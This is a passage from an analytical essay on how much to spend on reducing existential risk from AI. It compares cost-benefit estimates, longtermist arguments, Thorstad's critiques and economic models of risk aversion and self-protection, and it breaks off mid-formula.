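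Jones repeats the original results in slides from August 2025, and still concludes in the abstract of a chapter published that year that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI safety is justified in most scenarios. That may be right for people who accept the 5% median risk from the survey of AI researchers, but it doesn't follow for someone who puts the risk at 1%, unless safety spending is more effective than in the baseline.

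The rough sum needs the same correction, but the correction weakens its conclusion less. The 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, about $1,000 per person, and it covers the whole decade. For 330 million Americans that comes to $330 billion, or $33 billion a year, which is still a large programme. For the same 1% risk, the rough sum now supports spending $330 billion, while the full model supports spending nothing. The results differ because the two calculations make different assumptions about the first dollars spent, and a smaller budget makes that difference easier to see.

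### From a share of GDP to a list of measures

Shulman and Thornley begin with a list of measures against the risks from nuclear war, pandemics and AI, including vaccines, safer laboratories, a network to detect new pathogens in wastewater, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of global catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, which includes disasters that leave survivors but excludes a loss of human control in which few people die.

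The benefit to Americans follows in four steps:

1. The catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so an American's chance of dying in it is at least 5/9.
2. Cutting the risk by 0.1 points lowers each American's risk of death by at least 0.055 points. Across 330 million people, that prevents 181,500 deaths in expectation.
3. At $7 million each, the bottom of the official range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
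4. The benefit may come only at the end of the decade. Discounting it by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion.

The list passes the cost-benefit test, since its benefits of $646 billion are about 1.6 times its $400 billion cost. About 80% of the life-years saved would go to Americans already alive, and their share of the benefits, $517 billion, also exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley chose cautious inputs. They think a cut of 0.5 points is more realistic, which raises the ratio above 5, and with the official central value of life and a 3% discount rate it exceeds 20.

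Other conventions are less favourable. Health economists often value a year of life in good health instead of a whole life. At $100,000 a year, Shulman and Thornley's method gives a benefit of $412 billion, so the list barely passes. At $50,000, a threshold that American medical researchers often cite, the benefit would be about half the cost. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure dates from the 1990s, that nobody has updated it for inflation or rising incomes, and that many of the individual measures would still pass.

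The whole calculation depends on the 0.1-point reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley use published estimates to put the total risk from the three sources at about 1.85% per decade, so they are claiming that $400 billion would remove a little over a twentieth of it. They admit that they don't fully defend this claim. They illustrate it, without adding evidence for it, by asking the reader to imagine a vast set of worlds that match our evidence about this one, and they suggest that the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them.

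Pandemic measures have better support, because milder pandemics happen often enough for us to estimate their frequency. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad come about once a century, an annual risk of about 1%. Lowering that risk to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the pandemic measures cost. There is no similar record of AI disasters, so the fact that the whole list of measures is worth its cost doesn't show that the AI measures are.

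### The AI budget alone

Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance. Their own inputs show how much this money would have to achieve. If *r* is the cut in the probability of catastrophe, the budget breaks even when

*r* × 5/9 × 330 million × $7 million ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $10 billion,

so *r* is about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1.5 in 100,000. How demanding that is depends on the size of the risk:

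| Risk of AI catastrophe this decade | Share of it that $10 billion must remove |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015% |
| 1% | 0.15% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% |
| 0.01% | 15% |
| 0.001% | more than all of it |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can support this budget if they think it would eliminate at least 1/65 of that risk. For someone who puts the risk at 1 in 100,000, even eliminating it entirely would not justify the budget, because the whole risk is smaller than the reduction required. Jones suggests in his slides that spending $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, is "straightforward to justify". If AI would kill everyone and a life is worth $10 million, that spending breaks even, before discounting, if it lowers the risk by 3 in 100,000, which is 0.3% of a 1% risk.

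Whether the $10 billion would reduce the risk enough to justify spending it depends on how effective the first dollars are. Jones's formula starts from a guess about how much spending a year's GDP, roughly $31 trillion, would reduce the risk. In the formula, each dollar does almost the same amount of good when spending is low, so $10 billion lowers a 1% risk by only about 1 in a million, less than a tenth of the reduction needed to break even.

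Parson's formula, in which each doubling of spending removes the same fraction of the risk, gives a very different answer. If current spending would total $1 billion over the decade, in line with Shulman and Thornley's estimate of less than $100 million a year, adding $10 billion multiplies spending by 11. With Jones's low figure of 0.01 for effectiveness, this multiplies the risk by 11 to the power of −0.01, or about 0.976, reducing it from 1% to 0.976%. That cut of 24 in 100,000 is about 200 times as large as on Jones's curve, and the budget easily passes the cost-benefit test. With an effectiveness of only 0.001, the cut is 2.4 in 100,000 and the budget still passes, but narrowly.

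A small research budget can be worth its cost when a share of GDP is not, because the most promising work can come first and later measures often have less risk left to reduce. Shulman and Thornley illustrate the second point with engineered diseases. Suppose a dangerous outbreak has a 10% chance of happening and a 10% chance of becoming an existential catastrophe if it does, for a total risk of 1%. Safer research halves the chance of an outbreak, and early detection halves the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either measure alone cuts the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but adding the other cuts it by only another 0.25.

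Early money can also achieve little if there are too few trained researchers to use it, or if nobody knows yet which work will matter for systems that don't exist. The two curves differ by a factor of 200 and neither comes from data about AI safety, so the result depends heavily on a guess.

### What the effectiveness figures rest on

Jones acknowledges the gap, ending the simple calculation in the slides with the words "Incomplete so far: how effective is mitigation?" The only support offered for the figure of 0.01 is a statement that it seems plausible. The baseline assumption about a year's GDP is equally hard to check, because no country has spent close to that much on a safety problem.

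He starts by comparing AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a disease that killed roughly 0.3% of those at risk, so it might reasonably pay as much to deal with AI. He grants that 4% may not have been the right amount. The economist Danial Lashkari objects to the comparison in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* because the pandemic plainly caused deaths and the costs of fighting it were well defined, while both the danger from AI and the investment that would reduce it are less clear. People who stayed at home in 2020 knew how that lowered their chance of infection, but people who fund research on AI have no comparably direct way to tell how much it lowers the risk.

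Lashkari also doubts that safety spending can be separated from the development of AI. Many proposed safety measures would change how fast companies build AI or what they build. The premium then includes the benefits that people lose or have to wait for, which a $10 billion budget leaves out.

### Paying to remove the whole risk

Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach much larger numbers in *The Economics of p(doom)* by asking what fixed share of the world's consumption a benevolent planner would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk from AI completely. In one case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction immediately. If it doesn't, there is a further 1% chance that an AI which began with good goals, but which people can't correct, causes extinction fifty years later. The planner would give up at least 10% of consumption to avoid these two risks at every growth rate and discount rate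 Growiec and Prettner tried. If AI makes the economy grow by 30% a year and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, the share is about 25%.

The calculation assumes that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Cutting consumption by a constant share then lowers wellbeing by the same amount every year, and the planner raises the share until that reduction equals the expected loss from extinction. The paper calls this assumption conservative, since people who gain less from extra wealth would give up even more consumption to survive.

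Growiec and Prettner compare the 10% with actual spending on AI safety, which is close to zero as a share of world output, and conclude that underinvestment is "colossal". But a willingness to pay for complete safety doesn't show that spending can achieve it. To turn the 25% into a budget, they would need an estimate of how far spending lowers the risk, which their model doesn't contain.

The planner also counts people not yet alive and assumes that very fast growth continues indefinitely. The results imply that growth accounts for nearly half of the value of survival when the economy expands by 30% a year. At 5% growth, the planner gives up about 15% of consumption instead of 25%. Someone who expects AI to be useful but not to transform the economy, or who counts only people alive today, should therefore expect to pay less. The calculation is better evidence that a 1% risk can matter enormously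 than that a particular programme is worth its cost.

### Small risks and everyone dying at once

Studies of the value of a statistical life usually measure changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000, for one person at a time. A 1% risk is a hundred times larger. Multiplying $10 million by a 10% risk of death implies that a person would pay $1 million to avoid it, which few people could afford. Jones's full model accounts for this, because giving up consumption hurts more as less of it remains, but the simple figure of $100,000 does not.

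The $10 billion budget doesn't have this problem. It costs each American about $30, and at the break-even point it lowers each person's risk of death by a little less than 1 in 100,000, a smaller change than economists usually measure. The value of a statistical life should be at least as reliable for a small purchase like this as for any other.

A harder problem is that extinction would kill everyone at once. If a road accident kills one person, that person's family, work and country continue. Growiec and Prettner argue that people can partly make up for the risk of their own death by having children, but that nothing comparable protects against extinction. They cite work on evolution suggesting that we should be more averse to a risk that everyone shares than to the same risk faced by each person separately. If so, figures from dangerous jobs understate what people would pay to prevent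 extinction.

The effect may also run the other way. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Paradox of Doom*, find that the risk of extinction belongs in the discount rate, which sets how much less people value later things. People who expect humanity to end soon have less reason to invest in the future, including in its safety, so acknowledging the risk "reduces the incentive to prevent it", as the paper's subtitle says. People may choose badly when they decide what to pay, but ordinary cost-benefit analysis takes its values from such choices.

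A permanent loss of human control might leave people with long lives but no say over their future. Lashkari mentions other possible catastrophes without mass death, such as an extreme concentration of economic and political power. The value of a statistical life can't be used to price these outcomes, because it measures only what people pay to avoid dying. A calculation that counts only deaths values them at zero, which is surely too low.

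### Who pays when everyone benefits

The United States has only about 4% of the world's people, so most of the lives its spending might save are elsewhere. A measure that is good for the world can therefore fail a test that counts only American lives. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a programme that costs $1 trillion and cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points. On their cautious inputs, the programme is worth $646 billion to the United States alone, so it fails the test, but it would pass if several countries shared the cost.

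Smaller countries face a more extreme version of this. Suppose a country of 5 million people values each life at $7 million, as in the American calculation. If it paid the whole $10 billion for AI safety alone, the work would have to lower the risk by about 0.1 percentage points to break even, 66 times as much as for the United States. Its citizens would be better off if another country paid, and the citizens of every other country can reason the same way. Adding up the benefits for the whole world solves that problem, but the value of a statistical life rises with income, so the global total would count a death in a poor country for less than a death in a rich one, which many people would find unacceptable.

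Economists use the word "externality" for a harm to people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Leigh, in his Australian Treasury lecture, calls extinction "the last externality". A company that delays a product to make it safer bears most of the cost of the delay, while nearly all the extra safety benefits other people. In the interview with Gilson, Jones calls the result a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. Each company reasons that its rivals will race anyway, and that it may at least be more careful than they are.

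The incentives may be bad even for the companies. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. In the model, once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. A company's low spending on safety is therefore poor evidence that safety isn't worth buying.

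Governments can pay for safety research themselves or change what companies have to pay. Jones suggests taxing the specialized chips used to train AI systems and spending the revenue on safety research. He also compares AI with nuclear weapons, which countries have controlled partly through international agreements. Such agreements matter to the calculation because American spending on safety research protects Americans only if the companies that build the most dangerous systems, in any country, use the resulting methods.

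## The case from the long-term future

Ordinary cost-benefit analysis measures a catastrophe mainly by the deaths of people already alive. Some philosophers think this leaves out most of the loss. In 1984 Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of humanity with a war that kills everyone. He held that the second would be many times worse, although it kills only slightly more people, because it would also prevent all future human lives. If he was right, the loss *L* in the insurance test is so large that a tiny reduction in risk can justify almost any premium.

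### Counting the people who might live

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began with the number of people the universe could support. He supposed that 10 billion people could live around an average star, and that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. On those figures, more than 10 trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay in settling the supercluster.

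Bostrom concluded from this that anyone who wants as much total wellbeing as possible should put safety far ahead of speed, even though the argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could cause would last years or decades. If a good future would last a billion years, lowering the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years, which is 1% of that time.

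The argument doesn't depend on space travel. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom imagined Earth supporting a population of a billion people for another billion years. If each person lives for a century, that makes 10¹⁶ lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 1 in 100 million, would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

### A calculation for AI safety

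In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) argue that effects on the far future are the most important feature of what we do today. They argue that changing the odds of human extinction has lasting effects, because extinction is permanent and a humanity that survives its present dangers could last a very long time. This is their reply to the objection that the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to predict. They make the same argument about an AI takeover, because a system in control could copy itself indefinitely and would never age.

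They compare AI safety with bednets that protect people from malaria, which save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. The calculation for AI has four steps:

1. The chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction in the coming century is at least 0.1%.
2. Spending $1 billion carefully would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. This lowers the risk by 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 100,000.
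3. There are 10 million lots of $100 in $1 billion, so each $100 lowers the risk by 1 in a trillion.
4. Multiplying by the expected number of future people gives the number of lives that each $100 is worth.

| Estimate of future people | Number | Lives per $100 | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times |
| Low | 10¹⁸ | 1 million | 40 million times |
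| Restricted | 10¹⁴ | 100 | 4,000 times |

The main estimate depends on small chances of futures with enormous populations. For example, a 0.01% chance that people fill the Milky Way adds 10³² lives to it. Whether such small chances should count for so much is the problem of fanaticism. The restricted estimate at least leaves out the most speculative futures. It assumes 10 billion lives a century for a million years, roughly as long as a typical mammal species lasts, with no settlement of space and no conscious computers.

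A 0.1% risk is an optimistic estimate. The optimal spending in Jones's model was zero at that level, so counting future people can reverse the verdict. The second step is the weak point, because Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence shows what AI safety work achieves. But their argument leaves a lot of room for error, since on the restricted estimate, spending $1 billion on safety would still do as much good as spending it on bednets if it prevented only 1 in 400,000 of the catastrophes.

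Their other examples are less favourable. On the restricted estimate, $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids saves 0.00003 lives, and $100 spent on health systems to prevent pandemics saves 0.02. Both do worse than bednets. AI safety is the only one of these long-term investments that does better than bednets on cautious assumptions about population, and its effectiveness is also the hardest to check.

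### Thorstad's objection

The calculation treats surviving this century as if it secured the whole million years. But if the danger continues, people who escape one catastrophe may soon meet another. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) develops this objection with a simple model that he takes from Toby Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is

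*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

This comes to only four centuries' worth of value if the risk is 20% per century, but 999 centuries' worth if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose that safety work cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, and leaves later risks unchanged. If humanity survives this century, it gets the century's own value and the future that follows, which together are worth

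*v* + *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* = *v*/*r*.

The work raises the chance of surviving by *fr*, so its value is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The level of risk cancels out because a higher risk leaves more for safety work to remove but also shortens the future that the work protects. Halving a 20% risk is therefore worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk. Since *f* cannot be more than 1, even eliminating this century's risk gains no more than one century's value. That is still a great deal, but far less than Bostrom's estimates.

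Thorstad also tries assumptions more favourable to safety work. If the value of each century rises linearly over time, a 10% cut in this century's risk is worth 50*v* when the risk is 0.2% but only 0.5*v* when it is 20%. If the work somehow cut the risk by 10% in every future century, it would still be worth only five-ninths of *v* at a risk of 20%.

### What this means for optimists

Thorstad's objection targets people who believe both that the risk is very high and that reducing it has astronomical value. It weakens the insurance argument much less, since that argument assumes that things will probably go well. In the model, each unit of added probability that we survive this century is worth *v*/*r*, where *r* is the risk in each later century. Adding one percentage point is therefore worth 0.05*v* if that risk is 20%, *v* if it is 1%, and 10*v* if it is 0.1%.

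Applying the same correction to Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, with their assumptions about AI safety unchanged, gives these results:

| Risk in each later century | Lives per $100 | Compared with bednets |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 2 times |
| 1% | 1 | 40 times |
| 0.1% | 10 | 400 times |
| None for a million years | 100 | 4,000 times |

Someone who expects later centuries to be safe has much more reason to pay for a given reduction in existential risk now than someone who expects one danger after another. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calls this a "dialectical flip" because people who stress how dangerous the future is may be weakening their own case.

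But optimists about this century have less risk to remove. If the risk is 0.1% in this and every later century, eliminating this century's risk is worth *v*, the same as if the risk were 20% in every century. The argument is strongest for someone who thinks AI poses an appreciable risk now but later centuries will be very safe.

### Whether the danger will pass

Many people who worry about extinction do expect this pattern. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilizations go through a dangerous period after they invent powerful technology, and that those which learn to control it become safe. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis. He works out the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period:

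| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6*v* | 0.9*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 16*v* | 8.3*v* | 2.8*v* | 0.4*v* |
| 0.01% | 160*v* | 82*v* | 26.9*v* | 3*v* |

Reducing the risk has large value only if the danger ends soon and the risk then becomes very low. A person with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend, and a long life ahead if they survive, should spend heavily to stay alive. If the same danger lasted all year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did on the first day, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

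Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. New technology is the usual reason for thinking that we are in danger now, and future technology will be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad thinks their accounts lack detail. If countries united, a government that now serves 5% of the world's people would serve all of them. It would then have at most twenty times as much reason to reduce the risk, an increase far too small to support the argument.

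Thorstad takes an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. As people become richer, extra consumption adds less to their wellbeing and they have more to lose, so they should spend a growing share of their income on safety. Risk would rise at first and later fall towards zero, as some economists think pollution does. Thorstad objects that Aschenbrenner's model makes consumption the source of danger, whereas the risks from AI and engineered diseases come mainly from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a method for pushing asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. The model also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others.

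These doubts are good reasons not to assume that the danger will pass, but the argument doesn't require confidence that it will. Suppose there is a 99% chance that each later century carries a 20% risk and a 1% chance that each carries a 0.01% risk. The expected value of surviving this century is then 0.99 × 5*v* + 0.01 × 10,000*v*, or about 105*v*, whereas a calculation from the average risk of about 20% would give only about 5*v*. Most of the 105*v* comes from the small chance of a very safe future, which makes the case stronger on paper but more dependent on an improbable outcome.

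Thorstad also sets aside the possibility that AI will end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilization under a single system that can manage every other risk. This omission is important for AI safety because people who expect a well-aligned superintelligence to protect us from later dangers have a specific reason to think that later risks will be low, and so to value avoiding a failure now. However, people might lose control of their future in exchange for that protection.

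### Errors in the calculations

In *Three mistakes*, published in *Ethics* as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2024), Thorstad traces many of the largest figures to specific errors.

One mistake is to confuse the risk in a single century with the total risk over all of them. Bostrom's figure of 100 million lives depends on adding 1 in 100 million to the chance that humanity survives for the full billion years. For humanity to have even a 1 in 100 million chance of surviving that long, the risk would have to stay below about 2 in a million in each of 10 million centuries. If the risk is 20% in every century and we lower only this century's risk by 1 in 100 million, the gain is 10⁻⁸ × 1 billion lives ÷ 0.2, or 50 lives.

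Another mistake is to ignore other dangers when valuing protection against one of them. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost of saving a year of life by spending $250 billion on protection against biological catastrophe. One of their models put it at $18 to $50. When Thorstad includes a total risk of 20% a century from all causes, the cost rises to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending also lowers the biological risk only in this century, the cost is $35,000 to $100,000, or $1,800 to $5,000 if the total risk is 1% a century. The best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100. A government that values a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars might still find the spending worthwhile, but it would no longer be an exceptional bargain.

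The remaining error is to assume that there will be as many people as the Earth or the galaxy could support. Demographers expect the world's population to peak by 2100 at no more than 11 or 12 billion and then decline. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which birth rates settle at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. With 25 billion future people, Greaves and MacAskill's $100 saves 0.025 future lives, the same number of lives as $100 spent on bednets. Counting future people would then make extinction about four times as bad as the deaths of everyone now alive, instead of thousands of times as bad.

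Nobody can predict birth rates over thousands of years, so this projection should lower our estimate of the future population without replacing it. Space settlement might produce far more people, though perhaps more slowly than enthusiasts assume. Christian Tarsney models settlers expanding at a tenth of the speed of light. In his model, $1 million spent on preventing extinction does more good than $1 million spent on global health if the risk of extinction is below about 1.34% a century. When Thorstad gives each colony a thousand years to mature before it sends out more settlers, the threshold falls to about 0.145%. Conscious computers might not face the demographic limits at all, since their makers could design them to multiply.

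### How much sacrifice the argument demands

Shulman and Thornley think this argument "overshoots". For example, with 10¹⁴ future people, cutting the risk by 1 in a million saves 100 million lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $700 trillion, more than twenty years of American GDP.

A government that acted on such figures could pay scientists large salaries to stay away from any technology with even a slight risk. It could build underground colonies whose residents stay for life and train to restart civilization. To pay for this, it could raise taxes on consumption and cut pensions, medical care, parks and the arts. It might also hold back new medicines. Shulman and Thornley conclude that no democracy could adopt and maintain this policy, because most voters have only limited concern for future generations.

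Shulman and Thornley would have governments fund whatever passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, and also spend what citizens are willing to pay for moral reasons. If each American would contribute $5 a year to protect the distant future, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a catastrophe could rebuild. They expect this approach to achieve most of what the more extreme policy would, because governments would fund the best measures first and later ones would add less. Willingness to pay may also grow. In one survey, the share of people who thought extinction was uniquely bad rose from 23% to 50% when researchers asked them to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when researchers told them to suppose future life would be much better than today's.

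Ord rejects the charge that the argument demands too much. He argues that valuing people equally whenever they live doesn't require unlimited sacrifice, just as valuing them equally wherever they live doesn't. A moral theory can limit what it demands of people, and especially what governments may force them to give up for others. Some reasons for preventing extinction also don't depend on the number of future people. For example, a person might feel bound not to break a chain of some 10,000 generations. The spending Ord proposes on existential risks is modest. He would raise it to at least a hundred times the current level of less than 0.001% of world output, with perhaps 1% as a long-term goal.

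Shulman and Thornley reply that their objection concerns only the argument from the enormous number of future lives. They accept that other arguments for protecting the future avoid the problem, but say that a government can't use them to work out how much risk reduction it should require for each $1 billion. Both sides seem right. Limits on sacrifice do prevent extreme policies, but those limits then determine the budget, which would stay the same even if there were a million times as many future people.

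The argument is more secure as a claim about how to spend the next dollar than as a claim about how much to spend in total. Greaves and MacAskill say they aren't sure that strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent 10% of its output on the best measures for the long term. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, likewise distinguish the "minimal" version that the standard arguments support from more expansive versions, and leave open which is more plausible.

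### If failing to create people is no loss

Some people reject the argument's first step because they believe that making people happy is good but making more happy people is neither good nor bad. Philosophers call this view neutrality. On this view, if future people are never born, nobody has lost anything. Thorstad notes that neutrality can defeat the argument however large the numbers are, whereas his own criticisms only shrink them. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which people tended to judge that creating happy people is good, but the survey doesn't settle whether they are right.

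Neutrality has less force against some AI catastrophes. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI that took power might fill the galaxy with conscious workers, or serve a dictator who wanted a vast number of subjects. In either case the population would be large whether or not safety work succeeded, but success would affect how well that population lived. Someone who sees nothing wrong with an empty future could therefore still want to prevent one in which a vast population is miserable.

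On stricter views, an action is good only if it makes some particular person better off. Bostrom observes that almost anything we do changes who will be born, so we usually can't make future people better off in this sense. He therefore considers what people already alive would lose from extinction. If they each lost an average of 40 years of life, preventing extinction would be very important but would have to compete with relieving poverty and disease.

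Bostrom adds that technology might give some existing people extremely long lives. They would then lose an enormous amount to extinction, but they could also die of old age before the technology arrives. Someone who cares only about existing people would have to weigh those deaths against the risk of catastrophe, and could not accept almost unlimited delay for the sake of safety.

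## The case from risk aversion and precaution

People who buy home insurance usually expect to lose money on it, because insurers have their own costs and charge more than they expect to pay out. A homeowner with an expected loss of $2,000 a year might still pay $2,500 for full cover, because losing a $600,000 house would be far more than 240 times as bad as losing $2,500. Economists call this attitude risk aversion. If it applies to AI, safety work is worth more than a calculation of expected deaths implies, even without assuming a high risk or a vast future population. Whether it applies depends on what kind of precaution safety work is and which outcome people most want to avoid.

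### Three ways of dealing with a loss

Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker set out the standard classification in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972). Market insurance moves money from the good outcome to the bad one, since the owner pays a premium in either case and receives a payout only after a fire. Self-insurance makes the loss smaller, as sprinklers do once a fire has started. Self-protection makes the loss less likely, as new wiring does. Measures against AI catastrophe can be sorted in the same way:

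| Measure | What it changes | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research and testing | The probability of a catastrophe | Self-protection |
| Refuges and food stores | The number of people who die in one | Self-insurance |
| Liability cover for AI companies | Who pays for the damage | Market insurance |

A measure's type can depend on which loss we have in mind. A refuge that keeps 10,000 people alive hardly changes the death toll of a catastrophe that kills billions, but it might prevent extinction, so it is self-protection against extinction. Refuges are more promising against a pandemic than against a superintelligence that is looking for survivors, and they would not restore human control.

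Liability insurance can encourage self-protection if the insurer can observe what the insured company does. Suppose an AI company has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 billion of damage, so a fair annual premium is $20 million. If a safety measure halves the chance and the insurer lowers the premium to match, the company saves $10 million a year and will pay up to that much annually for the measure. If the insurer can't observe the measure, the premium stays the same and the company saves nothing by adopting it. Ehrlich and Becker, in a passage quoted by the blog Healthcare Economist, concluded that insurance would then usually discourage self-protection, a problem known as moral hazard.

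Even a well-informed insurer would ignore the risk of extinction, because extinction adds nothing to the claims it expects to pay. A company that reduces this risk therefore gets no discount on its premium. Ihori and McGuire's *National Self-Insurance and Self-Protection Against Adversity* studies countries that have to protect themselves against some dangers because no market will insure them, and humanity is in the same position. The comparison with insurance may therefore mislead us about how a cautious person should behave.

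### A dispute about life insurance

*Rethinking expected value*, an online essay, objects to treating a small chance of saving many lives as equal to saving a few for certain. It compares saving one life for certain with a 0.1% chance of saving 1,000. Both save one life in expectation, but the gamble fails 999 times in 1,000, and the essay argues that it is irrational to be indifferent between them. The author argues that averages are a good guide when a gamble can be repeated many times, but that humanity has only one Earth to save.

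A reader asked whether a healthy 30-year-old, with less than a 0.1% chance of dying, was irrational to buy cheap life insurance. The author replied that an insurance company can predict its losses because it pools the risks of millions of customers, while humanity faces a single gamble. The reader pointed out that the question was about the customer, who can die only once. The reader was right. Pooling lets a company afford to sell the policy, but the customer would want it regardless of how many other people bought it.

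The author then gave a better reason to doubt the comparison. Extra money is worth less to people the more they have, so it makes sense to give up a little while they are comfortable in order to avoid ruin. Lives are different, since the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first. This removes the usual reason for buying insurance, but it doesn't support the author's preference for the certain rescue. If every life counts equally and nothing else matters, the two options are equally good, so preferring the certain one requires a separate aversion to the risk of achieving nothing. *On expected utility, part 2*, which defends accepting one-shot gambles that we will predictably lose, grants that expected utility theory only requires our choices to be consistent and that we must decide for ourselves what is worth it.

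Another reader said that humanity can make many attempts to reduce the risk. The author answered that we still need a way to compare those attempts with more certain ways of helping. Repetition also helps less than it seems to, because safety work changes nothing if no catastrophe was coming, just as most people who buy safe wiring never prevent a fire. Suppose that 100 independent measures each have a 1% chance of preventing an AI catastrophe that would otherwise happen. The chance that at least one works is 63%. But if the catastrophe had only a 1% chance of happening, the chance that all this work changes the outcome is about 0.63%.

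### When a cautious person should not pay

Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1984), in *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Increased Risk Aversion*, showed that more cautious people should spend more on self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, but not always on self-protection, which reduces its probability. An insurance policy improves the worst outcome, but paying for prevention makes it slightly worse, because the loss may still happen after the money is spent.

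Suppose that a person has wealth of 100 and might lose 50. For a payment of 5, they can cut the probability of the loss by 10 percentage points. The payment equals the fall in the expected loss, so someone who cared only about average wealth would be indifferent. Economists often represent risk aversion by measuring wellbeing as the logarithm of wealth. If the payment removes a 10% risk entirely, the person compares

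- not paying: 0.9 × ln 100 + 0.1 × ln 50 = 4.536
- paying: ln 95 = 4.554

and pays. If the same payment reduces the risk from 90% to 80%, the comparison is

- not paying: 0.1 × ln 100 + 0.9 × ln 50 = 3.981
- paying: 0.2 × ln 95 + 0.8 × ln 45 = 3.956

and the person keeps the money. The most they would pay for the same 10-point cut falls as the risk rises:

| Fall in the risk | Highest payment |
|---|---|
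| 10% to 0% | 6.70 |
| 50% to 40% | 4.76 |
| 90% to 80% | 3.71 |

In this example, caution raises the payment above 5 only if the risk starts below about 43%.

*The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024) gives the example of a person with wealth of 200 who faces a 65% chance of losing 100 and can pay 30 to reduce that chance to 35%. Paying changes neither the person's average wealth, which is 135, nor the variance, the usual measure of how spread out the outcomes are. But it lowers the worst outcome from 100 to 70, so people who especially dislike risk at the bottom of the range, which economists call downside risk aversion, will refuse to pay.

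Later research found that more risk-averse people spend more on self-protection if and only if the probability of loss is below a certain threshold. That threshold depends on whose preferences we compare, so no single percentage applies to everyone. Peter also reports a result by George Sweeney and Randolph Beard that rules out any general ranking of people by caution. For any two people, the first would spend more on some form of protection, and the second would spend more on another. Doubts about whether the protection works make the effect of risk aversion even harder to predict, because an unreliable safeguard adds another way to pay for protection and still suffer the loss.

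The insurance argument fits the low-probability condition because it grants that a good outcome is likely. Caution normally strengthens the case for prevention for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 1%, but someone who puts it at 90% can't assume this, at least for losses of money.

Extinction differs from a loss of money because people who die in a catastrophe are no worse off for having spent part of their savings. If the worst outcome is equally bad whether or not we paid, risk aversion favours protection at any probability. Suppose the person in the example pays only if they escape the loss, much as a client might pay a lawyer only for winning. When the risk falls from 90% to 80%, they escape one time in five, so a fee of 25 costs the same on average as the earlier payment of 5. They accept, because their wellbeing is then 0.2 × ln 75 + 0.8 × ln 50 = 3.993, compared with 3.981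 if they do nothing.

Real spending on AI safety falls between these cases, because people miss the money while they are alive but not if everyone dies. Hofmann's *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving* examines payments that people make before the risk arrives. When people can also save, greater risk aversion again raises self-protection only if the probability of loss is small enough. People still survive the later loss in that model, as they might survive a loss of control to AI.

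### Giving more weight to bad outcomes

The declining value of money explains caution about wealth, but it is harder to apply to lives if each life counts equally. The philosopher Lara Buchak gave another account of caution in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She argued that a rational person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes of a gamble, even if each unit of what they care about is worth the same to them. If *p* is the probability of the good outcome, a gamble is worth

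bad + *r*(*p*) × (good − bad).

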